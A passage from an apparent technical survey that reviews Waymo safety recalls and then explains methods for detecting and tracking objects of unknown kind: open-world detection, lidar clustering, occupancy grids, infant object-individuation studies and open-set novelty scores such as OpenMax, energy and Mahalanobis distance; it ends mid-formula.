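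NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software sometimes let them collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more between February and December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024, months before it filed the recall, and wrote that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of further collisions.

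Waymo attributes these collisions to how the system detected the barrier or how it responded, without specifying which. The filing is therefore not evidence that the software detected a chain but could not classify it. The software may have missed some barriers and misjudged others after detecting them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when they detect a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded lane of this kind on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. The system had treated the water as potentially impassable, but its response was inadequate, because a car that enters deep water can lose control even at a lower speed.

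On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA required it to amend the report to describe that remedy. The interim restrictions reduce how often the cars encounter floods but don't change how they respond to them.

In its school-bus recall of December 2025, Waymo also described a fault in how its cars responded. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm drove on too early. Because the cars had first reacted to the bus, the defect Waymo describes was not simply a failure to notice it. NHTSA had opened its investigation after a media report of a Waymo car that failed to stop and remain stopped near a school bus.

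Waymo completed the software update for this defect in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it was completed, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 vehicles and aims in part to find out what caused the later incidents.

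### Construction zones and closed lanes

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explicitly concerns recognition. It covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo filed the report with NHTSA on 17 June 2026 and amended it on 2 July.

According to the filing, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, in one incident on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo attributes these incidents to the cars' failure to recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo writes that the system in these cases gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so recognition may not have failed there.

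Even the Phoenix incidents may not have involved anything outside the software's known classes, since a system can have a category for closure signs and still miss a particular sign. The filing has no mention of an object that the software detected and marked as unknown.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after both groups of incidents, updated the software in all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, so they no longer had to confirm the zone before responding.

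Similar incidents occurred that autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondhand account of the next filing, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Three of the cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame.

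On 6 November, a Waymo robotaxi tried to get past a line of police vehicles holding back freeway traffic while officers cleared debris. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how the police used their cars to block it. The video shows the robotaxi edging towards a gap and hesitating, but it cannot show whether the software had recognised the roadblock.

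Waymo stopped all its US freeway driving and, on 19 November, filed two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo said only that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. It was still working on a remedy. Its description does not show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and responded wrongly.

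The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. According to AutoSpies, the collision happened on 8 May 2026. The car had stopped at the officer's signal, but when passing traffic hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

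On this account the car had interpreted the signal correctly, so the crash was not a failure to classify. As in the Tempe crash, the system had already detected the information it needed, but that information stopped affecting the car's behaviour when the officer was out of sight. In Tempe, this happened when a label changed.

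## How can a system detect an object without knowing its kind?

In Tempe, the car's sensors detected the woman even though the system never settled on a label for her. Sensors that measure distance can detect an object without identifying it because they respond to surfaces. A lidar registers a sofa on the road just as it does a parked car. A camera-based detector trained on labelled photographs may miss the sofa entirely.

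### Unlabelled objects as background

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. To train one, annotators draw a box around every object of the known classes in thousands of photographs and leave everything else unmarked. The detector learns to give a candidate region the class of a labelled box if the two overlap closely enough, and to treat all other regions as background. If a street photograph shows labelled cars and an unlabelled sofa, marking the sofa as an object counts as an error, and training adjusts the detector's parameters to make that less likely.

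Many objects unknown to a detector have already appeared in its training images, where it learned to ignore them. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a basic difference between detection and classification. Two standard training datasets, Pascal VOC and COCO, label only 20 and 80 classes respectively.

Missing an object is a different failure from calling a dog a cat. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that when a detector overlooks an object, the rest of the system has nothing to act on and no sign that anything is missing. A novelty score cannot recover the sofa, because the system computes scores only for boxes the detector has drawn. However, training on background does not reliably prevent wrong names. Joseph and colleagues cite earlier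 tests in which detectors gave unknown objects the names of known classes, often with high confidence.

### Grouping laser returns

A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each marking a place where a pulse of light hit a surface. A program can find obstacles in it without learning any classes:

1. It fits a surface to the road and removes the points that lie on it.
2. It links each remaining point to every other point closer than a set distance.
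3. It treats each linked group as one obstacle and draws a box around it.
4. It matches boxes between successive scans to estimate how each obstacle is moving.

The choice of linking distance causes most of the errors. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, their points on a surface facing the sensor are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 metres, 17 cm at 50 metres and 35 cm at 100 metres. With a linking distance of 30 cm, the program merges two nearby people standing 25 cm apart and splits a truck 100 metres away into separate points. Engineers can increase the linking distance with range, but the program then merges more objects that are far away. Removing the road surface can also remove a plank lying on it.

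Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, list sparse and incomplete scans, irregular sampling and varying density among the main difficulties with 3D data. They also note that geometry provides information that a flat image lacks. But geometry does not always distinguish objects that a driver needs to treat differently, since a plastic bag and a rock of the same size can produce similar groups of points.

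### Occupancy grids

Another method divides the ground into small cells and estimates, for each one, the probability that something solid occupies it. Moravec and Elfes introduced this representation, the occupancy grid, for mobile robots in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (1985). If a beam returns from a certain distance, the cells it crossed are probably free and the cell where it stopped is probably occupied. Bayes' rule gives the update for each cell:

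odds after = odds before × P(measurement | occupied) / P(measurement | free)

Suppose a cell on the road ahead has a 10% chance of being occupied, which is odds of 1 to 9. In this invented example, the sensor reports a return from an occupied cell 70% of the time and from a free cell 10% of the time, so each return multiplies the odds by 7. After the first return the odds are 7/9, a probability of 44%. After a second they are 49/9, or 84%. If the second beam had instead passed through the cell, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the probability would have fallen to 21%.

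This calculation doesn't use object classes, but it assumes that errors in successive measurements are independent. If spray from a truck caused both returns, the second would add little information, but the estimate would still rise to 84%.

A basic grid also assumes that nothing moves. A person crossing the road occupies one cell and then the next, but the grid does not link those cells to one moving person. Later versions also estimate a velocity for each cell.

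### Objectness scores

An ordinary photograph doesn't record distances, so a camera-based system needs another way to find objects of unknown kind. Many use an objectness score, which estimates how likely a box is to fit closely around some object, whatever its class. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, computes this score in its first stage, which proposes regions that may contain objects, and assigns classes in its second. But the first stage learns to separate labelled objects from everything else, so it also learns to reject objects that were not labelled in the training images, such as a sofa.

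Pershouse, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection*, changed what the first stage learns. Their detector, OW-RCNN, predicts how well a box fits, and it learns this only from regions with labels, so an unlabelled sofa never serves as a negative example. One measure of fit is centerness. For a point at distances l, r, t and b from the left, right, top and bottom edges of a box,

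centerness = √[min(l, r)/max(l, r) × min(t, b)/max(t, b)]

A point at the centre of a box has a centerness of 1. A point halfway up the box, 10 pixels from its left edge and 50 from its right, has a centerness of √0.2, or about 0.45. OW-RCNN also predicts how much the box overlaps the true one, and the objectness score is the geometric mean of the two predictions. It reports an unknown object if no known class scores above 0.05 and the objectness score exceeds 0.69.

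Before this change, the detector reported no unknown objects. Afterwards, it found 37.6% of the unknown objects labeled in the test images. Its mean average precision on known classes, a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 64.9 to 62.9. Some of its boxes enclosed only legs or eyes, and others enclosed patches of background. An eye also has clear boundaries, so how well a box fits is not enough to determine what counts as one object.

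An ordinary detector may already contain some of the information needed to detect unknown objects. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) divided the total size of the numbers in a detector's last hidden layer by the count of positive ones. The result separated unknown objects from background better than the detector's confidence did, but it was also high for small fragments and for boxes at the edge of the picture. So they combined it with confidence and the size and position of the box in a small model that trains within minutes. This model needs some labelled unknown objects, from a set of about 500 images.

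On everyday photographs, the combined score found 39.2% of unknown objects, compared with 37.4% without the new measure, so most of the performance came from the other information. Labelling affected the result more than the new measure did. The same method found 48.1% on the original test set, which had 433 unknown objects marked. The 39.2% comes from a version that Zhang, Lu and Betz re-annotated, raising the number to 1,853.

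### Open-world detection and its metrics

Joseph and colleagues defined a task called open-world object detection, in which a detector must mark objects outside its known classes as "unknown" without having labelled examples of unknown objects. It must later learn some of those objects' classes once people supply labels. In the researchers' test, the 20 Pascal VOC classes are known at the start. The other 60 COCO classes count as unknown until they are introduced in three further steps.

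The detector ORE builds on Faster R-CNN. In each training picture, it finds the regions it rates most likely to contain an object, among those that do not overlap a labelled box, and automatically labels them "unknown". It also learns features that place objects of the same class close together and far from other classes, treating "unknown" as a class. It then uses a score computed from the logits to separate known from unknown objects.

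Joseph and colleagues measured confusion between the two in two ways. Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects to which the detector gives a known class. Wilderness Impact compares precision, the share of detections that are correct, with and without unknown objects in the test:

Wilderness Impact = (precision on known classes alone) / (precision with unknown objects present) − 1

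If unknown objects lower precision from 0.80 to 0.75, the Wilderness Impact is 0.067. In the first step of the test, Faster R-CNN had an open-set error of 13,396 and a Wilderness Impact of 0.070. ORE reduced these to 8,234 and 0.022. A reference detector trained with labels for all the classes still had an open-set error of 7,080, so training on every class would not have removed most of these mistakes.

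Neither metric measures whether a detector finds unknown objects, so one that missed all of them would get a perfect score of zero on both. Later papers therefore report unknown recall, the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector finds, but a detector can raise this figure by drawing more boxes. *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* (2023) calls unknown recall "inherently flawed" because it doesn't measure the accuracy of the detections. *Open-set object detection* (2024) recommends average precision for unknown objects, which also accounts for false boxes and confidence scores.

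The number of false boxes can be very large. Pershouse and colleagues tested an earlier detector, OW-DETR, which found 4.38% of unknown objects with a precision of 0.49%, or about one correct box in 200. In the same test, OW-RCNN found 23.88% with a precision of 2.25%, or about one in 44. Both precision figures are too low because many real objects in the pictures have no labels, and a box around any of them counts as false.

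Pershouse and colleagues also tried relabeling any known-class detection from Faster R-CNN as "unknown" if its confidence was below 0.2. This method found 17.9% of unknown objects in the first step of the test, compared with 7.5% for OW-DETR and 4.9% for ORE without its final scoring stage. The purpose-built detectors did worse than a single threshold on an existing detector, and the original test's metrics had not shown this.

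Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Revisiting Open World Object Detection* that ORE's final stage had used validation pictures with labels for unknown objects, which the task is supposed to rule out. They also criticised the test pictures. The Pascal VOC ones label only 20 classes, so a correct detection of a traffic light counts as false, and some test pictures were near-duplicates. *Open World Object Detection* (2024), a survey, adds that related classes are split between known and unknown. For instance, cars and buses are known in the first step while trucks are unknown, so what a detector learned from buses may help it find trucks.

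Zhao and colleagues proposed two metrics that separate finding an object from recognising that it is unknown. Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. A detector marks 30 as unknown, locates another 20 but gives them known classes, and misses 50. Its unknown detection recall is 50%, because it located 50 of the 100 objects, and its unknown detection precision is 60%, because it marked 30 of those 50 as unknown. Ordinary unknown recall would be 30%, because it counts only the objects marked as unknown. Unknown detection precision does not count boxes around empty background, so it does not penalise a detector for drawing excess boxes there.

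### Recent results on street scenes

Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector on unknown objects they had added to street photographs. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to paint them into real scenes. Another detector then checked each painted object and corrected its box. They fine-tuned an ordinary detector on these pictures, with all the added objects in one extra class.

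They compared it with a detector trained only on known classes, and counted every box that detector drew as a report of an unknown object. Some of that detector's false detections may therefore be boxes around ordinary cars or pedestrians. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Test set | Training | Unknown objects found | Recall | False detections | Share of detections that were correct |
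|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | Known classes only | 142 of 557 | 25.5% | 144 | 50% |
| RoadObstacle | With added objects | 474 of 557 | 85.2% | 471 | 50% |
| RoadAnomaly | Known classes only | 445 of 731 | 60.9% | 6,772 | 6% |
| RoadAnomaly | With added objects | 419 of 731 | 57.3% | 1,222 | 26% |
| LostAndFound | Known classes only | 553 of 1,928 | 28.7% | 3,932 | 12% |
| LostAndFound | With added objects | 1,245 of 1,928 | 64.6% | 2,565 | 33% |

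Even after this training, the detector produced about one false detection for each unknown object it found on RoadObstacle, two on LostAndFound and three on RoadAnomaly. Average precision on known classes fell from 42.2 to 40.6. The detector did best on RoadObstacle, whose pictures, like the training pictures, show small obstacles from a driver's viewpoint. RoadAnomaly contains pictures from the web, some with dense groups such as a flock of sheep.

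Training on a variety of examples seems to matter more than having seen the particular object before. Of the 90 kinds of object added to the training data, 20 also appear in the test sets, so the detector might have done well only because it had trained on them. When Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 from training, average precision fell by at most 1.5 percentage points for one detector and 3.6 for another. Removing 20 unrelated kinds instead lowered the second detector's precision slightly more, by up to 4.1 points.

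*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) used confidence scores to pick out unknown objects in scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. Recall on the test scenes was 0.61 for unknown objects and 0.89 for known ones. A higher confidence threshold sends more objects to a larger model for checking, so the system misses fewer unknown objects but raises more false alarms about known ones. These figures may not apply to real streets, which are less uniform than simulated scenes.

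### Detectors prompted with text

An open-vocabulary detector compares regions of a picture with typed words, much as CLIP does with whole pictures, so a user can find sofas by typing "sofa", without retraining the detector. This solves much of the problem for objects that somebody has thought to name.

Miller and colleagues tested how detectors that search for a given list of classes handle objects not on the list. For each of 4,952 photographs, they gave seven detectors the names of only those COCO classes that were absent from the picture, so every detection was a mistake. Each detector made between 100,000 and 1.5 million mistakes, or about 20 to 300 per photograph. Mistakes with low scores do little harm because a threshold can remove them, so they pooled the mistakes with the correct detections from an ordinary test and looked for a threshold that would separate the two. At a threshold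 that kept 95% of the correct detections, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the remaining detections were correct, even though most of the detectors had a "background" option for things not on the list.

A system can look for unknown objects using a general word instead of a list of names. Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, on their added objects, naming the extra class either "OOD" or "anomaly". Using "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised average precision from 21.4 to 26.9 on RoadAnomaly but lowered it from 27.4 to 25.7 on LostAndFound. Fine-tuning also gave better results than prompts alone on all three test sets, for example 54.3 compared with 48.3 on RoadObstacle. A general word can therefore help, but its effect depends on the text model's training and on which objects appear, and someone must still choose the word in advance.

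### Object files

People can follow a thing before they know what it is. *The Reviewing of Object Files* (Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs, 1992) gives the example of onlookers who exclaim "It's a bird; it's a plane; it's Superman". The onlookers change their minds twice about what they see, but "it" refers to the same thing throughout. The paper proposes that the visual system opens a temporary record, called an object file, for each thing it attends to. The file stays linked to the thing through the thing's position and movement, and it can collect a colour, a shape and eventually a name. If the name changes, the visual system updates the existing file rather than opening another.

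In their experiments, people briefly saw letters inside separate outlines. The letters disappeared, the empty outlines moved to new positions, and a letter appeared in one of them. Participants named this letter as fast as they could. They were faster if it had earlier appeared in the same outline than in a different one. They had seen the letter equally recently in both cases, so the advantage must have come from the link between the letter and the moving outline.

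In Pylyshyn and Storm's *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), people watched a set of identical crosses move about a screen and kept track of up to five that the experimenters had marked at the start. The label "cross" could not have helped them pick out the marked crosses, since it fitted every item. The participants were all adults who had known the names of things for years, so the experiments do not show whether tracking develops without such knowledge.

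### How infants tell objects apart

Researchers study how infants perceive objects by measuring how long they look at a display, assuming that they look longer at something unexpected. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants lost interest, they saw either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. They looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had perceived a single rod behind the block. Infants who had seen a stationary rod showed no such preference, so the first group had joined the visible ends because they moved together.

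*Spatiotemporal Continuity, Smoothness of Motion and Object Identity in Infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment with four-month-olds. The infants saw an object go behind one screen, and then an object come out from behind a second screen, without anything crossing the gap between the screens. No single object can do this. The infants responded as though there were two objects, but when an object did cross the gap, they responded as though there were one.

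Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, asked whether infants also use differences of kind. A toy such as a truck came out from one side of a screen and went back behind it, and then a different toy, such as an elephant, did the same on the other side. The infants never saw both at once. When the experimenters removed the screen, there were either two toys or only one. An adult would find the single toy surprising. Ten-month-olds looked at it no longer than their usual preference for two objects would predict, which suggests that they had not inferred that there were two. If they had first seen both toys together, one on each side, they did expect two. Twelve-month-olds expected two even without seeing the toys together first.

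Xu and Carey concluded that infants first count objects by where they are and how they move, and only later by kind. They also found that ten-month-olds tended to succeed if their parents reported that they understood words for the objects. This fits the idea that names help infants tell objects apart, but the infants who knew the words may simply have been more advanced in other ways.

Later experiments cast doubt on the age at which this change occurs. In a simpler test by Wilcox and Baillargeon (*Object Individuation in Infancy*, 1998), a box went behind a screen and a ball came out. Infants aged seven and a half months looked longer when the screen was too narrow to hide both objects than when it was wide enough, as though they had inferred from the difference in appearance that there were two. Wilcox and Baillargeon argue that Xu and Carey's task was harder because infants had to compare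 a whole sequence of events with a separate final display. *The Human First Hypothesis* (Bonatti, Frot and colleagues, 2002) reports that even ten-month-olds succeeded at the original kind of task if one object looked human and the other did not.

These challenges concern the age at which infants begin to use appearance and kind. They don't undermine the evidence from four-month-olds, which suggests that infants can follow objects by position and movement before they know any names for them. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can pick out a thing without a category. Xu and Carey's view bears on this dispute because they regard "bounded physical object" as a very general sortal in its own right.

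### Keeping a track when the label changes

A machine can also detect an object before identifying its kind. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) starts from the question of what information a car's detector needs about an object. To avoid a collision, the car first needs the object's position, size and movement, which it can measure without a label. A tracker should therefore match new detections to existing tracks by position, size and predicted movement, and store the label as a property that can change. The label still helps with prediction because a dog, unlike a traffic cone, may turn suddenly.

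Suppose a car detects something beside its lane three times, half a second apart, at 6.0, 5.3 and 4.6 metres from the lane, and labels it "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle". A system that keeps one track calculates that the object is moving towards the lane at 1.4 metres per second and will reach it in 4.6/1.4, or about 3.3 seconds. A system that starts a new track each time the label changes has only one position in each track, so it cannot calculate a velocity. If it assumes that the object is stationary, it predicts that the lane will stay clear. Uber's system had this fault at the time of the Tempe crash.

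*Opening up Open-World Tracking* (2021) grades trackers on known and unknown objects together. Its metric combines the share of objects a tracker finds with how accurately it links detections over time. The metric does not penalise false detections, because only some objects in the videos are labelled. A good score therefore does not show that a tracker would avoid false alarms on the road.

Keeping a track when its label changes also carries a risk, because the tracker may have wrongly linked two nearby objects, in which case the track's history will give a false velocity. Size, shape and sudden jumps in position can help reveal such errors.

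A change of label is also stronger evidence of a second object when the system has lost sight of the first. If a bicycle disappears behind a parked van and a dog comes out at the other end, the system should infer that there are two objects, as Xu and Carey's twelve-month-olds appeared to do. It can then open a new track for the dog and keep the old one for the bicycle, which may still be behind the van.

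## How do methods decide that an input belongs to no known class?

A system that has found a sofa on the road can track it without a label, but it usually relies on a novelty score to decide that none of its known classes fits. Some scores measure the size of the logits, for example, and others measure the distance to stored examples. Each score works only if known and new inputs differ in what it measures.

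### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They began with the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with a plane placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. In their illustration, a classifier trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds labels everything on one side of the plane "dog", however far it lies from any training picture of a dog. A raccoon falls on that side, so the classifier labels it a dog.

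They call the region far from the known examples open space. Open space risk is the share of the region with a given label that consists of open space:

R(f) = ∫ f(x) dx over O / ∫ f(x) dx over S

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere, and O is the open space that gets the label. S is a large ball containing O and all the training examples of the class. Without the ball, both volumes could be infinite.

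Suppose a classifier uses a single feature with values from −100 to 100. The cats in its training data have values between 4 and 6, and we count values within 1 of that range as near them and the rest as open space. If the classifier labels everything above 3 a cat, the label covers a length of 97, of which 93 is open space, so the risk, which is the open share of the labelled range, is 96%. With an upper limit at 7.5, the label covers 4.5, of which 0.5 is open space, and the risk falls to 11%.

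A classifier could bring this risk to zero by accepting only inputs almost identical to its training examples, but it would then reject most new cats. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise R(f) + c × E(f), where R(f) is the risk, E(f) measures errors on the training data, and the constant c sets how much those errors count. Their classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane on the far side of the known examples, so that the class occupies a slab between the two planes. This reduces open space but does not bound it, because the slab still extends without limit along the planes.

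### OpenMax

The definition does not specify how to measure distance from the known data, or in what space. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) measured distance between lists of logits. Its method, OpenMax, replaces a trained network's softmax function with a version that has one extra output for "unknown".

The method relies on the whole pattern of logits, including those of the losing classes. A picture of a hammerhead shark usually produces high logits for other sharks and for whales too, but low ones for birds and baseballs. An unfamiliar picture may produce a high hammerhead logit without the rest of this pattern. OpenMax works as follows:

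1. For each class, it averages the logits of the training examples that the network labels correctly. The result is a typical list of logits for the class.
2. It measures how far each of these examples lies from the average and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, supplies the reason for using this distribution.
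3. For a new input, it ranks the classes by logit. For each of the top α classes, it measures the distance d from the input's logits to the class average and computes the probability that the input is an outlier for that class: F(d) = 1 − exp(−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ). The constants τ, λ and κ come from step 2.
4. It multiplies the logit of the class in rank i by a weight, 1 − F(d) × (α − i)/α. The higher the class ranks, the more an unusual distance reduces its logit.
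5. It adds up everything it has subtracted from the logits. The total becomes the logit for "unknown".
6. It applies softmax to all the logits, including the new one. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The paper's printed algorithm omits the "1 −" in the formula for F(d), but its text makes clear that it means this cumulative probability.

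Suppose the three-class classifier gives a picture logits of 5 for cat, 1 for truck and 0 for airplane, and α is 3. The picture's logits are far from the average for cats, so its outlier probability for cat is 0.9. They are even farther from the average for trucks, so its outlier probability for truck is 1. The weight for cat is 1 − 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.4, which reduces its logit to 2, and the weight for truck is 1 − 1 × 1/3 = 2/3, which reduces its logit to 0.67. The logit for "unknown" is the sum of these reductions, 3 + 0.33 = 3.33. Softmax then gives "unknown" 73%, cat 19%, truck 5% and airplane 3%. Ordinary softmax on the original logits would give cat 97.6%.

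The outcome changes if the picture shows a dog whose logits are typical of a cat. With an outlier probability of 0.05 for cat, the cat logit falls only to 4.83, and OpenMax returns "cat" at 96%. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an unknown species of shark may produce logits too similar to those of known sharks for the method to reject it, which is why they kept the second test in step 6. They also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but the proof relies on distance between logits, so it doesn't cover new objects whose logits match those of a known class.

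"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 pictures of its thousand known classes, 15,000 of unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but receive confident labels. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 pictures correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without any threshold. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more distances made OpenMax reject more unseen and fooling images, but above 20 distances per class it rejected too many known ones. Developers also need some unknown images to choose such settings.

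### Scores from the logits

Simpler methods compute a score directly from the logits z₁ to zₙ of a trained network:

- Softmax confidence: novelty = 1 − the largest pₖ
- Maximum logit: novelty = −(the largest zₖ)
- Energy: novelty = −log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Softmax gives the same probabilities, 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%, to an input with logits of 5, 1 and 0 and an input with logits of 1, −3 and −4, because each logit of the second input is 4 lower. Energy is the negative logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. The sums are 152.1 for the first input and 2.79 for the second, so the energies are −5.02 and −1.02. A threshold of −3 therefore accepts the first input and rejects the second.

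The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials. In the example, this is 5 − 5.02 for the first input and 1 − 1.02 for the second, so both get −0.02. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, which the other two scores keep. Those two usually rank inputs similarly because the logarithm of the summed exponentials exceeds the largest logit by at most log n, where n is the number of classes. This limit is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

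Energy and the maximum logit rely on known inputs producing larger logits than new ones. Cross-entropy training does not directly require this, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. But Wang and colleagues found that known inputs tend to have feature vectors of greater magnitude. Logits are weighted sums of these features, so new inputs generally get smaller logits. In their tests on small images with an ordinary classifier, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 91.6% for softmax confidence.

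*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports a similar gain in a comparison of 17 scores on five combinations of network and known classes. Average AUROC was 79.2% for softmax confidence, 80.6% for energy and 81.0% for the maximum logit. None of these scores helps with a dog that produces a large logit for cat. They also fail on the brightened dog picture described earlier, because multiplying the logits makes the picture look even more familiar.

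Some methods adjust the features before computing the logits. ReAct caps any feature above a set limit, because inputs from unknown classes tend to produce a few abnormally large ones. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, this raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.0% to 86.2%. ASH sets all features below a certain percentile to zero. It relies on most features being near zero already, as they are in ReLU networks, so it can fail badly on transformers, whose features are spread more evenly.

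### Distances between features

A second group of scores compares an input's features with stored features of known inputs, because logits leave out much of what a network computes about an input. In a ResNet-50, for example, the logit for each class is only one weighted sum of 2,048 features.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of a class, relative to how much the class varies in that direction. If h is the input's list of features, μ the average for a class and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

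d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The novelty score is the input's smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to any known class. Suppose the cat class has its centre at (0, 0), and its two features vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. Inputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance. But the first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1 and the second has one of 2²/0.25 = 16, so the second is much more unusual for a cat.

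This score assumes that the features of each class form a single, normally distributed cloud. The usual version also assumes that all classes share the same covariance, which it estimates from their combined data. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers, so estimating it takes a lot of data. The calculation is more stable if every feature vector is first scaled to the same length. In the comparison by Yang, Kim and Bahk, the scaled version had an average AUROC of 83.6%, compared with 74.5% for the original. Scaling discards the magnitude that the energy score relies on, so the two scores use partly different information.

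The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025), in *Open Horizons*, compute it as the average distance from an input's features to the five closest training examples:

novelty = (1/k) × [‖h − h₁‖ + … + ‖h − hₖ‖], with k = 5

Other versions use only the distance to the k-th neighbour. The system must store the training features and search them for each input. When each example has many features, a few training examples can become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs, including inputs from unknown classes, which then look closer to the known data than they are.

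The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores depend heavily on the quality of the features. Bhatti and colleagues treated six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. With features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 48% and the nearest-neighbour score 53%, about as good as guessing. With features from CLIP, both reached 88%, and the energy score's AUROC rose from 65% to 87%. CLIP's training data probably included many pictures of the "unknown" classes, so the test does not show how well its features would separate objects absent from that data.

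*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) measures how much an input would add to the diversity of a class. The method first scales all feature vectors to length one. The diversity of a class is then 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues of XᵀX/N, where the N rows of X are the feature vectors of the class's training examples. These eigenvalues add up to one and measure how the examples are divided among directions. The diversity is 1 if all the examples point the same way and 2 if they divide equally between two perpendicular directions.

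The novelty of an input for a class is the increase in the logarithm of the class's diversity when the input joins it. Suppose a class has nine examples with identical features. A tenth identical example leaves the diversity at 1, so its novelty is zero. A tenth example in a perpendicular direction gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a diversity of 1/(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22, so its novelty is log 1.22, or 0.20. The full method averages novelty over the most probable classes, giving likelier ones more weight, and can subtract a similar measure computed for the whole training set. To save time, it keeps only the main direction of each class, which works best when most of the class's examples point in roughly the same direction.

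### Combining logits and features

An input can have large logits but unusual features, or ordinary features but small logits, so several methods combine the two. ViM first finds the directions in which the features of known inputs vary most. It then takes the part r of a new input's features that lies outside those directions, and adds the length of r to the energy:

novelty = a × ‖r‖ − log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

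Pasarkar and Dieng describe ViM as using the constant a to put the two terms on a similar scale, whereas Yang, Kim and Bahk describe r as the part of the features that does not affect the logits.

CORE, the method that Yang, Kim and Bahk propose, uses the direction of the leftover part instead of its length. If the network predicts a class whose weights in the last layer are w, CORE splits the features h into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it:

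h∥ = (h · w / ‖w‖²) w and h⊥ = h − h∥

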